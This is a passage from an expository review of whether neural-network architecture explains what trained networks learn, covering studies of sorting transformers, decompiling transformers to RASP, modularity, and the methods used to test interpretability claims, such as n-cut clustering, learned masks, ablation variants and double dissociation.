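The two failures have a common cause. In a sorted list of 32 different random numbers between 1 and 512, neighbours are about 16 apart on average. In a list of 256, they are about 2 apart. Small gaps are therefore rare in short training lists, where a network can handle them badly and lose almost no accuracy, but most gaps in long lists are small.

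These results support Flint on two points. Some networks had a serious fault despite perfect test scores, and knowing every component of the architecture would not have shown which ones. Gatmiry and colleagues could steer training towards either solution by changing the size of the starting weights in different layers, so the training set-up does carry some information about the result. But they learned what that information meant by studying trained networks.

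The same experiment is evidence that training can leave a division of labour between layers. In the networks that used both layers, the first mostly handled small gaps and the second large ones. For gaps in between, the first layer seems to give the second an upper limit. If the current number is 250 and the first layer attends to 262, the second looks for the next number between the two. When the researchers tested this by forcing the first layer to attend to a number they chose, the second layer's attention usually landed between the current number and the chosen one, but this stopped when the chosen number was very far away.

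Nobody had rewarded the networks for dividing the work like this. In most of them the first layer could handle a gap of 1 by itself, but in a minority it couldn't, so a simple account that gives each layer one job is only roughly accurate. Using both layers also isn't generally a sign of a better solution. When the team trained transformers to find the smallest number in a list, the ones that relied on a single attention layer did better on long lists.

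### Recovering a program from the weights

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) automates the procedure Flint imagined, writing pseudocode for a trained network. The method first translates a small transformer into a program in a language whose operations match those of the network. The translation is exact if one treats a standard rescaling step in the network as linear, but it is useless to a reader because the program's length grows exponentially with the number of layers. The researchers therefore remove every part they can without much effect on the output, and replace grids of learned weights with simple operations such as "equal to" where that works. They accept the short program as faithful if it gives the same answers as the original network on at least 90 percent of inputs.

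The method often produced a program short enough to read when the network also worked on inputs longer than those in training. One program found the most common symbol in a sequence by counting, and another checked brackets by tracking how many were open. The method did not find such a program for networks that failed on longer inputs.

This is evidence against Flint's premise that training doesn't tend towards solutions with a simple story, at least for small networks and tasks that already have short programs. Training found such solutions even though the loss measured only accuracy. The method may have failed on the networks that didn't generalise because they really are tangled, or because its assumption about the rescaling step tends to hold less well for them. And even with a 90 percent match, the other 10 percent may include the errors that matter most. Flint makes this complaint about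 a technique that trains networks to resemble decision trees. The tree and the network disagreed on 10 to 15 percent of cases, and the tree was no help in those.

### Objections to Flint's argument

In the discussion beneath the essay, one commenter pointed out that evolution is also a search process, yet organisms have parts at many scales. The commenter similarly expected deep learning to produce fairly modular minds, because search makes faster progress when it can change one part of a system without breaking the others.

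Flint partly anticipates this, suggesting that natural selection has some tendency towards separable parts because a genome can store only so much information, but adds that biologists have studied trees for centuries and still haven't finished explaining them. This usefully distinguishes having separable parts from having parts that are simple to explain. But if limited storage pushes evolution towards separable parts, then limits on a network's size or penalties on its weights might push training the same way, and the argument from the rarity of factored networks can't rule this out.

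Another commenter asked whether an artifact works because of its story, as in design, or because it passed an evaluation, as in search. The commenter granted that most things work for both reasons, since engineers design something, test it and try again. Flint replied that the story has to be true but need not play any causal role. An air conditioner would cool the room without its manual, which the manufacturer may have written last. Flint also thought that testing in design differs from a gradient step, because a programmer whose code fails usually learns of a general kind of failure and corrects both the code and the story.

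The commenter also worried that searching for a network and a story together could produce a story that merely scores well. Flint agreed that this wouldn't work, because a search process cannot determine whether a story captures how the network operates. Flint proposed instead to build the artifact piece by piece, so that people can build the story alongside it.

A commenter called evhub noted that any method for inspecting a trained network can become part of its training. If researchers can measure how interpretable a network is, they can add the measure to the loss. With a good enough measure, training would favor comprehensible networks, and the original argument would no longer apply.

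Sharkey and colleagues describe how sparsity, a popular stand-in for interpretability, can fail. Researchers often interpret a network by training a second, small network to describe the first one's activity in terms of features, with a penalty that keeps the number of active features low. Suppose the second network has one feature for "begins with e" and another for "elephant", so the word "elephant" activates both. If the first feature changes to "begins with e, except elephant", the word activates only one, which lowers the penalty but makes the feature harder to explain. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that under enough optimisation pressure, this kind of sparsity stops being a good stand-in for interpretability.

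Another objection is that the definition of a comprehensible artifact is too broad. An ordinary network might seem to meet it, because grids of numbers and a simple nonlinear function are all easy to understand. But the definition allows only a limited amount of construction between the parts and the whole. In a network, nearly everything of interest lies in how millions of simple operations combine, and there are no intermediate parts that can be understood on their own. Flint doesn't say how to measure the amount of construction, however, so the definition is clear for a car and a large network but hard to apply to cases in between.

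People may also not need to understand a program to trust it. One commenter noted that they can rely on a sorting program if it comes with a formal proof that it sorts. This works because mathematicians can state exactly what a sorted list is, but nobody has a comparable definition of a picture of a cat. The same commenter suspected that some tasks, such as turning a picture of a horse into one of a zebra, require so much detailed information that no good solution has a simple explanation. If so, the difficulty would come from the task itself, and neither search nor design would produce a solution that people could understand.

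Even a designed object can be hard to understand. A commenter argued that Isaac Newton could not work out much about a pile of smartphones if someone sent them to him. Flint answered that how comprehensible an artifact is depends on its documentation as well as the artifact itself, and that Newton could learn what he needed in under thirty years, since people alive today do. A trained network's documentation covers its architecture and training but not the function it learned.

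### Understanding the training algorithm

Components may not even explain the training. Lipton distinguishes between understanding a whole model (simulatability), its individual parts (decomposability) and the algorithm that trained it (algorithmic transparency). Linear models have algorithmic transparency because researchers know the shape of the loss and can prove that training arrives at a unique solution. Deep networks lack it, and Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody understood how their training procedures work or could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem. Training the sorting networks, for example, led to different solutions from different starting weights rather than to a unique one.

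Understanding the algorithm doesn't guarantee the other two, even for linear models. Someone who can prove that training found the best possible weights may still misread what one of them means. In Lipton's example of a model that predicts flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Old people are more likely both to get vaccinated and to fall ill, so the vaccine can look harmful if the model leaves out age.

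Flint's standard is close to decomposability, applied at every level from the whole artifact down. It demands less than simulatability, because a mechanic never has to think about the whole car at once. Lipton similarly observes that a decision tree can be very large even though each prediction uses only a small part of it. A balanced tree with about a million endpoints needs only 20 yes-or-no questions to reach one of them.

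### Where the parts people chose fail to match

If architectural components explained what a network learns, the natural way to take the network apart would be to split it into those components. Sharkey and colleagues treat this as the naive first attempt at reverse engineering. In their account, researchers reverse engineer a network by breaking it into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does and then testing those hypotheses. A poor choice of parts undermines the two later steps.

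Early work treated single neurons as the basic units of a network, following a doctrine in neuroscience about the nervous system. But many neurons are polysemantic, in brains as well as in artificial networks, and so are many attention heads. A head's attention pattern can also mislead people about what information the network is using. Experiments that edit or disable one layer at a time suggest that whole layers are too coarse a unit.

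Sharkey and colleagues also warn that the method a network learns may be foreign to the people who designed it. In one study, a small transformer learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12 if necessary. The network instead used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. Gatmiry and colleagues cite later work in which researchers found a second method for the same task and showed that changes to the architecture can determine which one a network learns. The architecture affected the result, but researchers had to examine the trained networks to find out how.

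This evidence comes mostly from networks designed for performance alone. It shows that ordinary components are poor units of explanation, but leaves open whether components chosen to aid explanation would be better. Sharkey and colleagues favour more research on such designs, but report that many attempts to make a network's activity interpretable through training have reduced performance, and that superposition has still returned.

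## The case that training produces structure without design

Attempts to train networks to be interpretable have often reduced their performance, so it may be better to look for structure that ordinary training already produces. People who expect to find such structure argue roughly as follows.

1. The world has parts that can vary separately.
2. A network with matching parts is easier to reach through many small improvements than a tangled network is.
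3. Training proceeds by small improvements, so trained networks should contain modules that nobody designed.

Flint draws the opposite conclusion, that gradient steps probably lead away from well-factored networks.

### Parts in the world

The weakest form of the premise about the world rules out very little, because Danhofer and colleagues proved that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is a composition of small ones. The argument requires a stronger premise, closer to Simon's near decomposability, in which the parts vary mostly independently. Temperature and terrain are an example, since a cold place can be flat or mountainous.

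A network can use far fewer dimensions if it represents independent parts separately. Suppose five parts vary independently and each has three possible states. Together they have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so giving the probability of every combination takes 242 numbers (the last one follows, because probabilities add up to 1). Giving the probabilities for each part separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes training transformers on artificial sequences for which the joint representation, covering every combination, had 242 dimensions and the factored one, covering each part separately, had 10. It concludes that transformers learn the factored representation.

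The premise would be false for a task where predicting any one part required detailed knowledge of most of the others. Encryption comes close, because in a good cipher, changing one letter of the message unpredictably changes a whole block of the output.

### Whether modular networks are easier to reach

Suppose a network does ten jobs and a random change improves one of them. In a tangled network, the change also affects the other nine. If each of those is as likely to get worse as better, the chance that none gets worse is 1 in 2⁹, or 1 in 512. In a modular network, the change affects only the job it improves. This argument for modularity is weaker for gradient descent, which doesn't make random changes. It calculates how every weight affects the total loss, so it can adjust many weights together to offset the harm.

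*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) provides evidence against this step. It found that a search that rewarded only performance kept producing tangled networks, even for a task with separable parts. The team evolved tiny networks with four input pixels on the left and four on the right. Each network had to detect whether both halves contained a pattern of interest. Over 25,000 generations, fitter networks tended to leave more offspring, with random changes. When selection depended on performance alone, none of the 50 runs ended with the left and right inputs in separate modules. When the team also selected for fewer and shorter connections, 56 percent of runs did.

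The networks evolved with a connection cost also performed better, with a median score of 100 percent against 98 percent for those evolved without one. When the task changed to detecting a pattern in either half, the networks evolved with the cost typically adapted in 3 generations and the others in 65.

So the argument was right that modules made further improvement easier, but that wasn't enough to produce them. The team found networks that performed perfectly at many levels of modularity, which helps explain why selection for performance didn't favour the modular ones. A connection cost increased modularity even on a task the team considered non-modular, detecting whether any four pixels were on. Clusters of connections are therefore weak evidence that a network has divided its task in a way people would recognise.

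The result may not carry over to large networks trained by gradient descent, though ordinary training may include something that works like a connection cost, such as weight decay, or varied training data may have a similar effect. Clune and colleagues describe earlier simulations in which networks evolved modules because the goal kept changing while its subproblems stayed the same, but a later attempt to reproduce this with small neural networks mostly failed.

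### Two networks that draw the same skull

The conclusion that trained networks contain modules would be false if researchers used a method capable of detecting modules and found none. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that comes close, from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture was the output of a small network that took a pixel's position and returned its colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the site randomly altered the parents' networks to make the next generation. One result was a picture of a skull.

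The team rearranged the network that draws the skull into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same architecture but random initial weights, to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical.

The networks are very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing a weight distorts the picture in ways that mean nothing to a person. Kumar and colleagues call this representation fractured, because it holds the same information in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because changing one thing also changes others. They thought it unlikely that rotating the network's activity would reveal cleaner features, partly because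 moving the weights in random directions also produced disorder.

The two networks have the same components and the same output, so neither the components nor the output can explain the difference between them. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to work out a network's internal steps from its design or who expects training to produce good structure by itself.

Drawing a single picture is an unusual task, though. A network may gain little from representing symmetry if it draws only one face, but it might gain a lot if it draws thousands. Kumar and colleagues see the picture as a small version of everything a large model does, because it shows the network's output for every possible input. They also give an example from the language model GPT-3, which correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals each time.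 This suggests that GPT-3 had no single method for addition, but wrong answers are only indirect evidence about internal steps. Such errors become rarer in larger models, but Kumar and colleagues point out that the fractures could remain behind correct answers, and researchers would then have to look inside the models to find them.

A follow-up paper, *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), points out that ordinary losses reward a network for fitting the data but not for having regular representations. It reports that adding a pressure towards regularity makes a network's activity look more like that of the Picbreeder networks. If this holds more widely, good internal structure may still require some design in the choice of loss.

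### Whether a plain architecture is easier to study

Some people make the stronger claim that a plain, uniform architecture is easier to study than an elaborate one. The pseudonymous forum writer 1a3orn (2023) defends a version of it in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*. The title refers to a common complaint that deep learning models are "giant inscrutable matrices", meaning huge grids of unintelligible numbers, and that researchers should build AI from something else.

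1a3orn replies that general intelligence probably requires a massive number of simple, uniform, connected units, since neither evolution nor engineers have produced it any other way. Of the known ways to build such a system, matrix operations are the easiest to study. Biological neurons fire at different times, which makes their interactions hard to follow. In a physical device built to resemble them, just reading the strength of each connection could be a huge task.

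According to 1a3orn, the remaining difficulty comes from the subject matter the network has learned. GPT-4 learned from text about almost everything, so its representations are bound to be complicated. 1a3orn is highly confident that any model that predicts text as well as a transformer will also be very hard to interpret at first.

Research tools provide another argument for uniformity, though the post doesn't discuss them. A transformer repeats the same few operations in every layer, so researchers can try a method developed for one layer on all the others. A system with twenty different hand-built components might need twenty methods. In a review below *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a reader makes a related point about Anthropic's work on extracting features from its language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The reader suggests that people can understand such systems if their contents are "organized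 and regular and repeatable". But layers that perform the same operations may still have learned very different things.

1a3orn's comparison is mainly with brains and brain-like devices, so it doesn't count against building a network from several smaller matrices joined by narrow channels. The subject matter can't explain all the difficulty either, since the two skull networks did the same task and one was much easier to understand. Superposition also depends partly on the activation function and layer width, which are design choices.

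### Why hand-built structure tends to lose

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the best-known argument against building in structure. It reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computing power eventually beat methods based on human knowledge. The program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to build in an understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton argues that built-in knowledge helps at first but then stops producing improvements, while computing keeps getting cheaper.

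Sutton compares how well systems played games or recognised speech, but not how well people could explain or repair them. A chess program built from human concepts lost to one that searched enormous numbers of positions, but it might have been easier to explain.

Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and urges researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them. If that is right, structure that arises in training may be as hard to use as structure that people build in. Sutton doesn't reject every architectural component, since the essay describes modern vision networks as using only convolution and certain kinds of invariance.

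The essay matters to interpretability mostly for practical reasons. If plain designs keep outperforming elaborate ones, companies will mostly use the plain ones, and people who need to understand the networks in use will have to study those, however hard they are to interpret.

### Reading the messages between modules

If trained networks contain modules, people may be able to learn a lot without analyzing the inside of every module. Modules that work together have to exchange information, and the receiving module can use a message only if it means the same thing each time. Suppose one part of a robot's network locates a cup and another moves the arm. If the same activity meant "left" one time and "right" the next, the arm would miss and the loss would rise. So training should produce a consistent message format. The channel that carries the messages is called an internal interface.

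An investigator who learned the format could read messages that nobody had seen before. For example, if each message gives a position, a size and a colour, with ten possible values for each, someone who has learned those 30 values can read all 1,000 possible messages. Interfaces would also be good places to intervene, because the receiving module already responds consistently to each message.

Some of the sorting transformers that Gatmiry and colleagues studied contain something like this. Their first layer seemed to pass an upper limit to the second, but even this simple format worked only over a certain range.

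Modules may communicate in a format that is consistent but very complicated, and a module may use a different format for each module it communicates with. *Beyond Language* (2026) provides indirect evidence by comparing the internal activity of five language models when the same concept appeared in different forms, such as ordinary language and mathematical symbols. Activity correlated with the concept at 0.10 to 0.20, with larger models tending to score higher, and with surface form at about 0.43 to 0.53. The models seem to have a partly shared code for concepts, but these correlations don't show whether separate modules use it to communicate.

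### Structure without a manual

The designer of a module can document its purpose, but when a module arises in training, researchers have to infer what it is for. They may also have to repeat this work for the next network, since copies of the same transformer learned different methods of sorting.

The modules may not line up with neurons or layers either. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) reports modules in subspaces (sets of directions in a layer's activity) in networks where no single neuron was specialised. An investigator then has to find each module as well as work out what it does.

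Structure may also be missing where people need it most. Kumar and colleagues expect fractured representations to cause the most trouble where training examples are sparse, because a network that has learned a principle only in disconnected pieces can't extend it to new cases. People also have few test cases there, so they depend more on understanding the network. Some of the sorting transformers fit this pattern, failing on small gaps, which were rare in their training lists. Whether large models fit it too is still a hypothesis.

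### Questions of fact that divide the three views

Several of the disagreements are about facts that researchers could establish by experiment:

- **Does training give each designed part the job that people intended?** If it doesn't, knowing the purpose of a component says little about the learned function.
- **Do networks with the same design and accuracy work in the same way inside?** The more they differ, the stronger Flint's case that components explain the training and not the result.
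- **Do networks trained only for accuracy contain modules that match parts of the task?** People who hope to rely on undesigned structure need this to be true, while Flint expects it to be rare.
- **Do those modules use formats that people can learn?** If someone who has studied a format can't predict the effect of a new message, finding the modules may not help much.
- **Does the structure hold up on rare inputs?** An explanation that works only on common cases could miss the faults that matter most.
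- **At equal accuracy, do people repair a network faster if its components were chosen for interpretability?** If a plain network and good tools work just as well, there is little reason to restrict the design.

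## How claims about architecture and interpretability are tested

Each of these questions needs an experiment that could turn out either way. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field relies too much on explanations that merely look right, and they show how to strengthen a claim in stages. Their example concerns neurons that respond selectively to one feature, such as curves. The claim that such neurons are the foundation of a network's function is too vague for any result to contradict. The claim that a network will contain them is testable, but finding them doesn't show that the network uses them. A better hypothesis is that disabling them will lower accuracy. The strongest version is that disabling a curve neuron will lower accuracy on round objects, and that the drop will be larger for more selective neurons. It is paired with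 a rival prediction that if the network relies on directions across many neurons, disabling one of those directions will do more damage than disabling single neurons.

The claim "Convolution makes networks interpretable" is too vague to test until someone specifies which networks to compare and what people should be able to do with them.

### Matched comparisons

To test how a component affects interpretability, a researcher can train two networks that differ in that component but have the same training data and performance, and then measure how easy each is to interpret. Equal performance matters because a network that has learned less may contain less to explain. For example, if a penalty on the weights makes a network both simpler and less accurate, it may be simpler only because it learned less.

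In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero. They found that making the weights sparser led to smaller circuits but made the models worse at predicting Python code, so they compared a sparse and a dense transformer with about the same loss on that code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the type of quotation mark that opened it, they looked for the smallest circuit in each model that could do the task. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average.

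Results from different architectures on different tasks can't replace such a comparison. Suppose one team finds a 10-connection circuit for closing quotation marks in a sparse network, and another finds a 1,000-connection circuit for translating a word in a dense network. The difference in size could come from the sparsity, the task, the training data or how hard each team tried to shrink its circuit.

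Matching two networks in one respect usually makes them differ in another. For example, Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability. Networks with equal average performance can also differ on rare inputs, as the sorting transformers trained by Gatmiry and colleagues did. Those transformers shared one architecture, so their differences also show why a comparison needs several trained copies of each design. With only one of each, researchers can't separate the effect of the component from that of the random starting weights.

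### Graph measures of modularity

One way to look for modules is to treat the network as a graph, in which the units are points and the size of each weight, ignoring its sign, is the strength of a connection. A possible module is then a group of units with strong connections inside the group and weak ones to the rest. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measured this with the normalised cut, or n-cut. For a division of the units into groups X₁ to Xₖ,

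n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ),

where W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the connections that lead out of group Xᵢ. To get vol(Xᵢ), one adds up the strengths of each unit's connections and then sums over the units in the group. A low n-cut means that the groups are well separated.

For example, a network might have two layers of four units, with a connection from every unit in the first layer to every unit in the second. Of these 16 connections, eight have strength 4 and eight have strength 1. The strong ones join the first two units of one layer to the first two of the other, and the last two to the last two. If one group contains the first two units of each layer and the other contains the last two, only the eight weak connections run between the groups, so W is 8 for each group. Every unit has two strong and two weak connections, which add up to 10, so each group of four units has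 a volume of 40. The n-cut is 8/40 + 8/40 = 0.4.

To judge whether 0.4 is low, one can shuffle the same weights and find the best division again. The 16 weights can be arranged in 12,870 ways, and only 18 of these, or about 1 in 700, allow a division into two groups with an n-cut as low as 0.4. In a smaller example with two units per layer, two strong weights and two weak ones, the best n-cut is still 0.4, but a third of all arrangements do equally well, so the score is not evidence that the network is unusual.

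Filan and colleagues compared most of their networks with 50 shuffled versions each. They call a network absolutely clusterable to the extent that its n-cut is low, and relatively clusterable to the extent that its n-cut is lower than those of its shuffled versions. Finding the best division of a large network would take too long, so they used spectral clustering, an algorithm that approximates it. Some of their networks had n-cuts close to zero because a few tiny groups of units had become almost disconnected from the rest. The low n-cut was therefore little evidence of how most of the network was organised, and the team trained replacements for those networks.

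The n-cut uses only the weights, so it can't show what a group of units does. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, instead grouped units by how similar their functions are, using the score

Q = Σ over groups (share of all similarity that lies within the group − share expected by chance).

Researchers used several measures of similarity between units, some comparing how units respond to inputs and others comparing how they affect the network's output. Measures of the same type mostly grouped the same units together, but there was little agreement between the two types, so the modules a researcher finds depend partly on the measure used. For instance, two units might both respond to whiskers, while one makes the answer "cat" more likely and the other "seal". An input-based measure would put them in the same module, but an output-based measure might not.

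### Learned masks

Another method looks for the weights that a network needs to do a given task. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) train a network as usual and then freeze its weights. They give each weight wᵢ a switch bᵢ, so that the network computes with wᵢbᵢ. Each switch is either 0 or 1, because intermediate values would rescale the weights, which could change what the network computes. They then train the switches on examples of one task only, adjusting the probability that each switch is on. A penalty on these probabilities turns off weights that the task doesn't need. Each switch starts with a 90 percent chance of being on, and at the end they keep the weights whose switches have a more than 50 percent chance of being on.

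Researchers can then invert the mask to remove the weights it had kept. If the network fails at the original task but can still do another one, those weights were necessary only for the original task. This test works only if the two tasks use separate weights.

A common measure of the overlap between two masks divides the number of weights they share by the number in at least one of them. This can make the masks look separate even when one contains the other, if their sizes differ enough. Csordás and colleagues trained a network both to add and to multiply, and found that multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights. Even if multiplication used every addition weight, the overlap would be 1/3.8, or about 0.26, which looks like a fairly clean separation. The team therefore also divided the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller mask, which would give 1 in that case.

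The main danger is that training a mask may assemble a subnetwork that does the task in a way the original network never did. Researchers have even obtained good performance on image tasks by training masks on networks with random weights. A mask that does the task is therefore only a hypothesis about how the original network does it.

### What to put in place of a disabled part

Ablation means disabling part of a network. The missing activity has to be replaced with something, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reviews the options. For example, a unit might have an activity of 4 after a double quotation mark and 6 after a single one, with both marks equally common.

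- Zero ablation sets the activity to 0. Later layers may never have received that value from this unit, so the network may fail because the input is strange and not because it needed the information.
- Noise ablation adds random noise to the network's representation of the input words and uses the activity that results. It has the same drawback.
- Mean ablation sets the activity to its average, 5. This removes the difference between the two marks but keeps the information that there was a quotation mark, because that is true of every example in the average.
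- Resample ablation copies the activity from another input, often one chosen at random, so it will be 4 or 6. If the other input has the opposite mark, a network that relies on this unit should close the string incorrectly.

The examples used in the average matter too. If they include ordinary code without quotation marks, mean ablation also removes the information that a mark was present.

Researchers must also decide, among other things, whether to disable a whole unit or a single connection, and whether to do so at every word or only at some. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. They also found that small changes in method could greatly alter a circuit's score for faithfulness, which is how well the circuit captures what the full network does.

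One such score uses sentences like "When Ann and Tom met, Tom gave a book to". The full model assigns a higher score to "Ann" than to "Tom" as the next word, and researchers calculate what percentage of that difference remains when only the circuit is active. If the difference is 4 in the full model and 3 in the circuit, the result is 75 percent. A difference of 5 in the circuit would give 125 percent, which is as far from the full model's behaviour as 75 percent is.

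Causal scrubbing is a stricter test. If two values of a unit's activity mean the same thing, as a researcher claims, swapping them should make no difference. If a part is irrelevant, replacing its activity with its activity on any other input, not just with its average, should make no difference either. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass this test. Disabling all the supposedly irrelevant parts at once can also hide errors that cancel each other out. Disabling random subsets of those parts makes this less likely.

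### Necessity and sufficiency

A circuit is sufficient for a task if the network can still do the task when everything else is disabled, and necessary if the network can't do the task when only the circuit is disabled. Miller and colleagues distinguish four ways to test a circuit. Two start from a normal input, and two start from an altered input, for example one with different names.

| Input | What the researcher does | Expected result if the circuit is right |
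|---|---|---|
| Normal | Disables the circuit | The network fails |
| Normal | Disables everything else | The network still succeeds |
| Altered | Gives the circuit the activity it has on the normal input | The network succeeds again |
| Altered | Gives everything else the activity it has on the normal input | The network still fails |

Restoring the circuit is a less demanding test than disabling everything outside the circuit, because the restored activity can still reach the output through connections that aren't part of the circuit.

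A part can be sufficient for a task without being necessary. If two parts can each do the same job, disabling either one alone has no effect, so a researcher who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither matters. A part can also be necessary for a task without being specific to it. Disabling the layer that reads the input would ruin every task, so if the network then failed to close quotation marks, that wouldn't show that the layer is the circuit for closing them.

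Leavitt and Morcos also point out that ablation shows what happens when a network loses a part it trained with, but not whether the network needed to develop that part. To test this, they trained image networks with a penalty on neurons that respond selectively to one class of picture. The networks largely did without such neurons, and some performed better. Like a matched comparison, this experiment changed the training and left the finished network intact.

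Showing that information can be read from a network's activity is weaker evidence than showing that the activity is necessary or sufficient for the network's behaviour. Saha and colleagues trained small networks to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a signal. Activity along one direction accounted for about 77 percent of the variation in motion, and another direction accounted for about 76 percent of the variation in colour. Yet removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percent, because the networks needed information spread over more directions.

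### Double dissociation

Suppose disabling part A ruins task 1 and barely affects task 2. Perhaps part A does task 1, but perhaps task 1 is just harder, so that any damage affects it first. The second explanation becomes much less likely if disabling another part, B, has the opposite effect. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation and regard it as the best evidence that two functions are separate in the brain. These invented accuracies show what it looks like:

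| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing disabled | 95% | 95% |
| Part A disabled | 45% | 91% |
| Part B disabled | 92% | 35% |

Saha and colleagues summarise such results in an index. They subtract the larger of the two side effects from the smaller of the two intended drops, and count any negative difference as zero. Here the intended drops are 50 and 60 points and the side effects are 4 and 3, so the index is 0.50 − 0.04 = 0.46. Using the smaller drop and the larger side effect prevents one impressive result from making up for a poor one.

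The parts can be subspaces as well as groups of neurons. Saha and colleagues disable a subspace by converting the network's activity into new coordinates, setting some of them to zero and converting it back.

Two parts of a network can show a double dissociation while doing the same kind of work. Csordás and colleagues trained a recurrent network to do two additions, each with its own inputs and outputs. Removing the weights that the first addition needed reduced its accuracy to 2 percent and left the second at 100 percent. Removing the weights for the second left the first at 99 percent and reduced the second to 2 percent. This is an almost perfect double dissociation, but the network had learned the same operation twice, in separate sets of weights.

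### Circuit size at a fixed loss

Researchers can compare networks by counting the connections in their circuits, without anyone having to understand them. The circuits must be compared at the same loss, because a circuit can always be smaller if it is allowed to make more mistakes. Gao and colleagues usually required a loss of 0.15 on each task, equivalent to always giving the correct answer a probability of about 86 percent. They trained switches for the units, much as Csordás and colleagues did for weights, and mean-ablated every unit that was switched off. They averaged the number of connections over the 20 tasks with a geometric mean, which kept one huge circuit from dominating the result.

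Gao and colleagues describe circuit size as only a proxy for interpretability. A circuit with ten connections may still be hard to understand if a unit's exact level of activity carries several meanings. To check that people could understand the circuits, the researchers chose three that looked simple and spent about a day on each.

Circuit size also depends on the method. Zero ablation, for example, can produce smaller circuits than mean ablation in the same network. If a network's modules are subspaces, counting neurons and their connections will make its circuits look large even if a change of coordinates would make them small. A comparison of circuit sizes therefore partly measures how well each network's features line up with its neurons.

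*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses a measure closer to understanding. It records how disabling a single weight affects a model's predictions across a large collection of text, then scores how much of that effect a proposed explanation accounts for. A short explanation that does not account for when the weight matters would get a low score, even if the weight belongs to a very small circuit.

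### Controls

A method for finding structure might find it anywhere. Controls show how much of a result comes from the method or the architecture alone.

The simplest control is an untrained network. If a method gives the same result on random weights, the result can't be about what the network learned. Some methods that highlight the important parts of an image fail this test. In an untrained convolutional network, each unit already responds only to a small patch of the image, so finding such units after training isn't evidence that training produced them.

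Another control is to train on meaningless labels. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work by Filan and colleagues, used images of random pixels with random labels. Before training, the networks had n-cuts between 2.3 and 2.45 when divided into four groups. Training on 60,000 of these images, too many for the networks to learn, left the average at about 2.34. Removing 90 percent of the weights then lowered it to 2.09, but shuffled versions of the same networks scored 2.08, so the drop came from removing weights and not from how the remaining ones were arranged.

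The result was different with only 3,000 images, few enough for networks trained without dropout to memorise. After weights were removed, these networks had an average n-cut of 1.88, compared with 2.01 for their shuffled versions. Networks trained on real pictures of clothing also scored 1.88. Learning therefore seems to produce clusters even when the task has no meaningful parts for them to match.

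Shuffled labels can also test a method that searches for modules. Saha and colleagues found subspaces for motion and colour with an average index of 0.26. When they shuffled the labels and searched again, the index fell to 0.01, and it was below 0.001 for random changes of coordinates with the same amount of stretching. They also tested a case where the method should fail. In pictures of handwritten digits, it could separate the content from the artistic style but not from the digit, because anything that identifies the exact content also identifies the digit.

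Researchers can also use nonsense tasks to test claims about circuits. If pruning can find a small circuit for a task the network never learned, as it did in one replication of the work on sparse transformers, the existence of a small circuit is weak evidence about the original network.

Disabling any large enough group of neurons will harm a network, so the natural control for ablation is to disable other parts of the same size. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) compared each cluster of neurons with 19 random groups of equal size from the same layer. If clusters were no different from random groups, disabling the cluster would do the most damage of the 20 about 5 percent of the time.

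### Tests with people

Leavitt and Morcos note that many studies of interpretability never test whether it helps people, as it is meant to. One way to test this is to show people an explanation and ask them to predict the model's output on new inputs. They cite two such studies, both on highlighting the parts of the input that seem to matter most. In one, the highlighting did not improve people's predictions of how a model would answer questions about images, and in the other it helped only slightly.

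Tests in which people use an explanation to predict a model's output need a careful baseline. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, someone who ignores the explanation and gives the correct answer will predict the model's output 90 percent of the time. Scoring predictions separately on the inputs the model gets wrong shows whether the explanation helps.

Another test is whether people can predict what a unit responds to. An experimenter might show them the pictures that activate it most and ask which of two new pictures will activate it more. Random guessing would score 50 percent. Using only extreme examples would make the task too easy, and artificial ones can be misleading. Leavitt and Morcos, for example, describe a neuron that responds most to random static. A method that generates the neuron's ideal picture might produce a plain grey square, and people who relied on that picture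 would make poor predictions. Even a perfect score would show only that people know what activates the unit, not what the network uses it for.

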